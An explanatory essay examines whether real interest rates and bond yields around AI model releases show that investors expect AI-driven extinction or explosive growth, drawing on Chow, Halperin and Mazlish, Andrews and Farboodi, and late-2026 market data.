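Someone who expects the world to end soon doesn't need to find an optimist to bet with. They can spend their savings or borrow. If enough people did this, lenders would become scarce and interest rates would rise. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this reasoning to argue that investors expected AI neither to transform the economy nor to kill everyone within thirty years. At the end of 2022, 30-year US government bonds paid only 1.6% a year above inflation, and the three thought either expectation would have pushed that rate much higher. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.)

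### Impatience, danger and growth

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In the simplest standard model, it is

r = ρ + h + g / σ

Here ρ is impatience, h is the annual risk of death, g is the expected annual growth in consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer next year or to die before then.

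Suppose impatience is 1%, expected growth is 1% and σ is 1, so the real rate is 2%. Someone who lends $100 gets $102 back after a year. If everyone comes to believe the 1.4% annual hazard implied by Manifold's price, the lender sees only a 98.6% chance of being alive to spend that money. To be as willing to lend as before, they need $102 / 0.986, or $103.45, so the rate rises by about 1.4 points, to about 3.4%. If everyone instead expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

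A long bond's yield depends on the average hazard over its whole life, so the timing of the danger matters too. The table shows roughly how many percentage points three beliefs would add to real yields in December 2026:

| What everyone believes | 5-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4% a year indefinitely | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4% a year until 2030, then 0.14% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
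| 10% over the next decade, then nothing | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The second row follows Manifold's prices for 2030 and 2100. If investors held those beliefs, the 30-year yield would barely change.

### Spending instead of betting

Someone who expects extinction has a reason to stop lending and spend their savings, because they benefit before the end and give up only money they didn't expect to live to use. A Yes share on extinction pays out only when money is worthless, so its price is not a reliable measure of the probability.

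Bond yields can therefore reflect the expected risk of extinction in a way that the price of a No share can't. That risk doesn't affect a trader's choice between a bond and a No share, since both are useful only to survivors, but it does affect the choice between buying a bond and spending the money on a holiday now.

Investors can also short long-term bonds, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later, to bet that other people will come to fear extinction. Frightened people have a reason to stop lending, and if that pushes interest rates up, bond prices fall and the investor keeps the difference. A speculator in Yes shares, by contrast, has to find a buyer who has no good reason to hold them. But if people become frightened only in the last few weeks, the short seller still has little time to spend the profit.

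### Other reasons for a high rate

A real rate three points above normal could mean that investors see a 3% annual risk of extinction or, if σ is 1, that they expect growth to be three points higher. The equation can't distinguish between these explanations. Stock prices don't help much either, because extinction would wipe out stocks and bonds alike, and faster growth could move stock prices in either direction. It would raise future profits, but also the interest rate at which investors discount them.

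Real interest rates rise if people expect to die in a catastrophe, but can fall if they expect to survive it in poverty. Investors who think AI might leave them poor save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. The standard equation represents this effect with a negative term for uncertainty about future consumption.

Ordinary economic forces also affect interest rates. Governments with large deficits and companies building data centres compete for savings. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion and says such borrowing is probably raising rates already. Yields on ordinary bonds also include compensation for inflation. Inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, remove most of that compensation, but their yields still include some extra return for the risk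 of holding a long bond.

### Growth forecasts, short lives and nuclear war

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the growth part of the equation by comparing professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations with real interest rates. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds where they could, and for a larger set of up to 89 countries they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields.

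With inflation-linked bonds, one extra point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger set, the figure was only 0.19. When they looked at changes over time instead of levels, the estimates averaged 0.53. The June 2026 version of the paper also finds a positive relationship, according to Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

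This is reasonable evidence that the mechanism exists, but growth expectations explained at most about a quarter of the differences in real rates, and usually far less. The forecasts also covered only ordinary growth. If real rates rise 0.53 percentage points for each point of growth, a jump from 2% to 30% growth would add about 15 points, but no country in the data came close to such growth.

None of these regressions tests the extinction term, so Chow and colleagues rely on other researchers' studies of people who expect to live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, families saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies may understate the effect of extinction, because a dying person can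 still save for their children. But they can't show what happens to interest rates when everyone learns at once that they may die sooner.

Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison. In the 1980s and 1990s, the economist Joel Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett looked for a link between that fear and saving. They used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and compared American saving during the Cold War with opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close scientists think the world is to catastrophe. Slemrod also compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that people tended to save less in countries where more people feared war.

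Chow and colleagues report that in the American results more fear of war went with more saving, which would count against their theory. This looks like a slip, because Russett and Slemrod titled their survey article "Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings", which fits the theory. The evidence is still weak, since the nineteen countries differ in many ways besides their fear of war, and someone who expects to survive a nuclear war has good reason to save for it.

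### Bond yields around AI releases

If investors think AI could soon make everyone rich or kill everyone, a surprisingly good new model should raise long-term real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi tested this using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, then repeated the test with 30 days on either side.

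Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years thousands of times. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, a movement as large as the real one appeared about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one.

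They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved closer or further away. The falls were concentrated in the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AI sooner. Leaving out any three releases didn't change the direction of the result, but sometimes made it statistically insignificant.

It is hard to explain this by saying that each new AI model made investors less afraid of extinction. In a simple version of the economic model, the average fall would correspond to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases that adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.9%. A probability that high is hard to reconcile with the 1.6% that 30-year bonds paid at the end of 2022, unless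 something else was pulling rates down strongly.

Andrews and Farboodi have more direct evidence against this explanation. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day both become worthless if everyone dies before then. A change in the risk of extinction should therefore move their prices by the same proportion. Around the releases, long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, so investors must have changed their expectations about something else too.

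Investors may have expected AI to make most people poorer, or expected wealthy shareholders to save their gains in safe bonds. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This weakens the argument that low rates rule out fear of extinction, because that fear could raise rates while other expectations about AI lower them. Rates are harder still to interpret because Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

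Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, investigated why estimates of the normal long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four such estimates during three-day windows around different kinds of news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around 26 AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it.

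That leaves most of the rise unexplained. Fear of extinction could in principle explain it, but the estimates rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. If investors were becoming afraid of AI, we would also expect rates to rise around AI news.

### Real yields in late 2026

Real rates are now much higher than when Chow and colleagues first wrote. On 23 November 2026, inflation-linked US bonds yielded 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). The ten-year yield had reached 2.91% by 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). An auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds in November produced the highest real yield since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026).

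The 30-year real yield has risen by about 1.6 points since the end of 2022, slightly more than a 1.4% annual hazard would add. Economic conditions could explain this rise even if investors have not adopted Manifold's view. The American economy grew at a rate of 4.3% in the third quarter and core inflation was 3.3% in October, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December. The ten-year real yield also reached 4.41% in January 2000, when hardly any investors were worried about AI.

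Yields across maturities don't suggest that investors fear extinction before 2030 either. Such a fear should raise the five-year yield most, yet that yield is the lowest of the three. Long bonds usually pay more because their prices swing more, so the five-year yield could still include a small premium for extinction.

If impatience and growth account for two points of a 30-year yield of 3.19%, as in the earlier example, the remaining 1.2 points would allow a 30% chance of extinction over thirty years. If expected growth is one point higher, the remainder would allow only about 6%. Interest rates are therefore a poor test of whether investors see a 5% or even a 20% chance of extinction, though they are a good test of whether investors expect 30% growth soon, because that would push rates far outside their normal range. Halperin similarly says that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect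 in interest rates.

### Few believers with limited money

The equation's extinction term assumes that everyone shares the belief. If people who own 5% of wealth believe in a 1.4% hazard and everyone else believes in none, the rate should rise by roughly 0.07 percentage points. Nobody could pick out a change that small, because the ordinary 30-year yield fell by 0.185 percentage points in six trading days in November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026).

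Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept that investors may be underestimating AI, but point out that anyone who recognizes this could profit by betting on higher real rates. In an efficient market, a few well-informed investors should be enough to correct the mispricing, because they can keep trading until the profit disappears.

That requires a lot of capital. The November auction alone sold $19 billion of inflation-linked bonds, all of one maturity. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars on the belief that powerful AI will arrive soon. But they mostly put the money into AI companies, where they hope to earn far more than they could by selling bonds short. People who expect extinction may prefer to give their money to campaigns or safety research.

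A short seller who is right that yields will rise can also be forced out before they do. An inflation-linked bond that yields 3.19% and makes a single payment in thirty years loses about 25% of its value if its yield rises by one point, and the short seller gains that much. If the yield falls by one point first, the bond gains 34%, and the lender may demand more collateral or close the position. Swings of this size are common. The ordinary 30-year yield moved by more than a point between February and October 2026.

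Someone who had sold such a bond short at the end of 2022, when it yielded 1.6%, would have made about 29% after inflation by late November 2026, before the costs of the trade. They would have profited because interest rates rose, but rates probably rose for reasons that had little to do with extinction.
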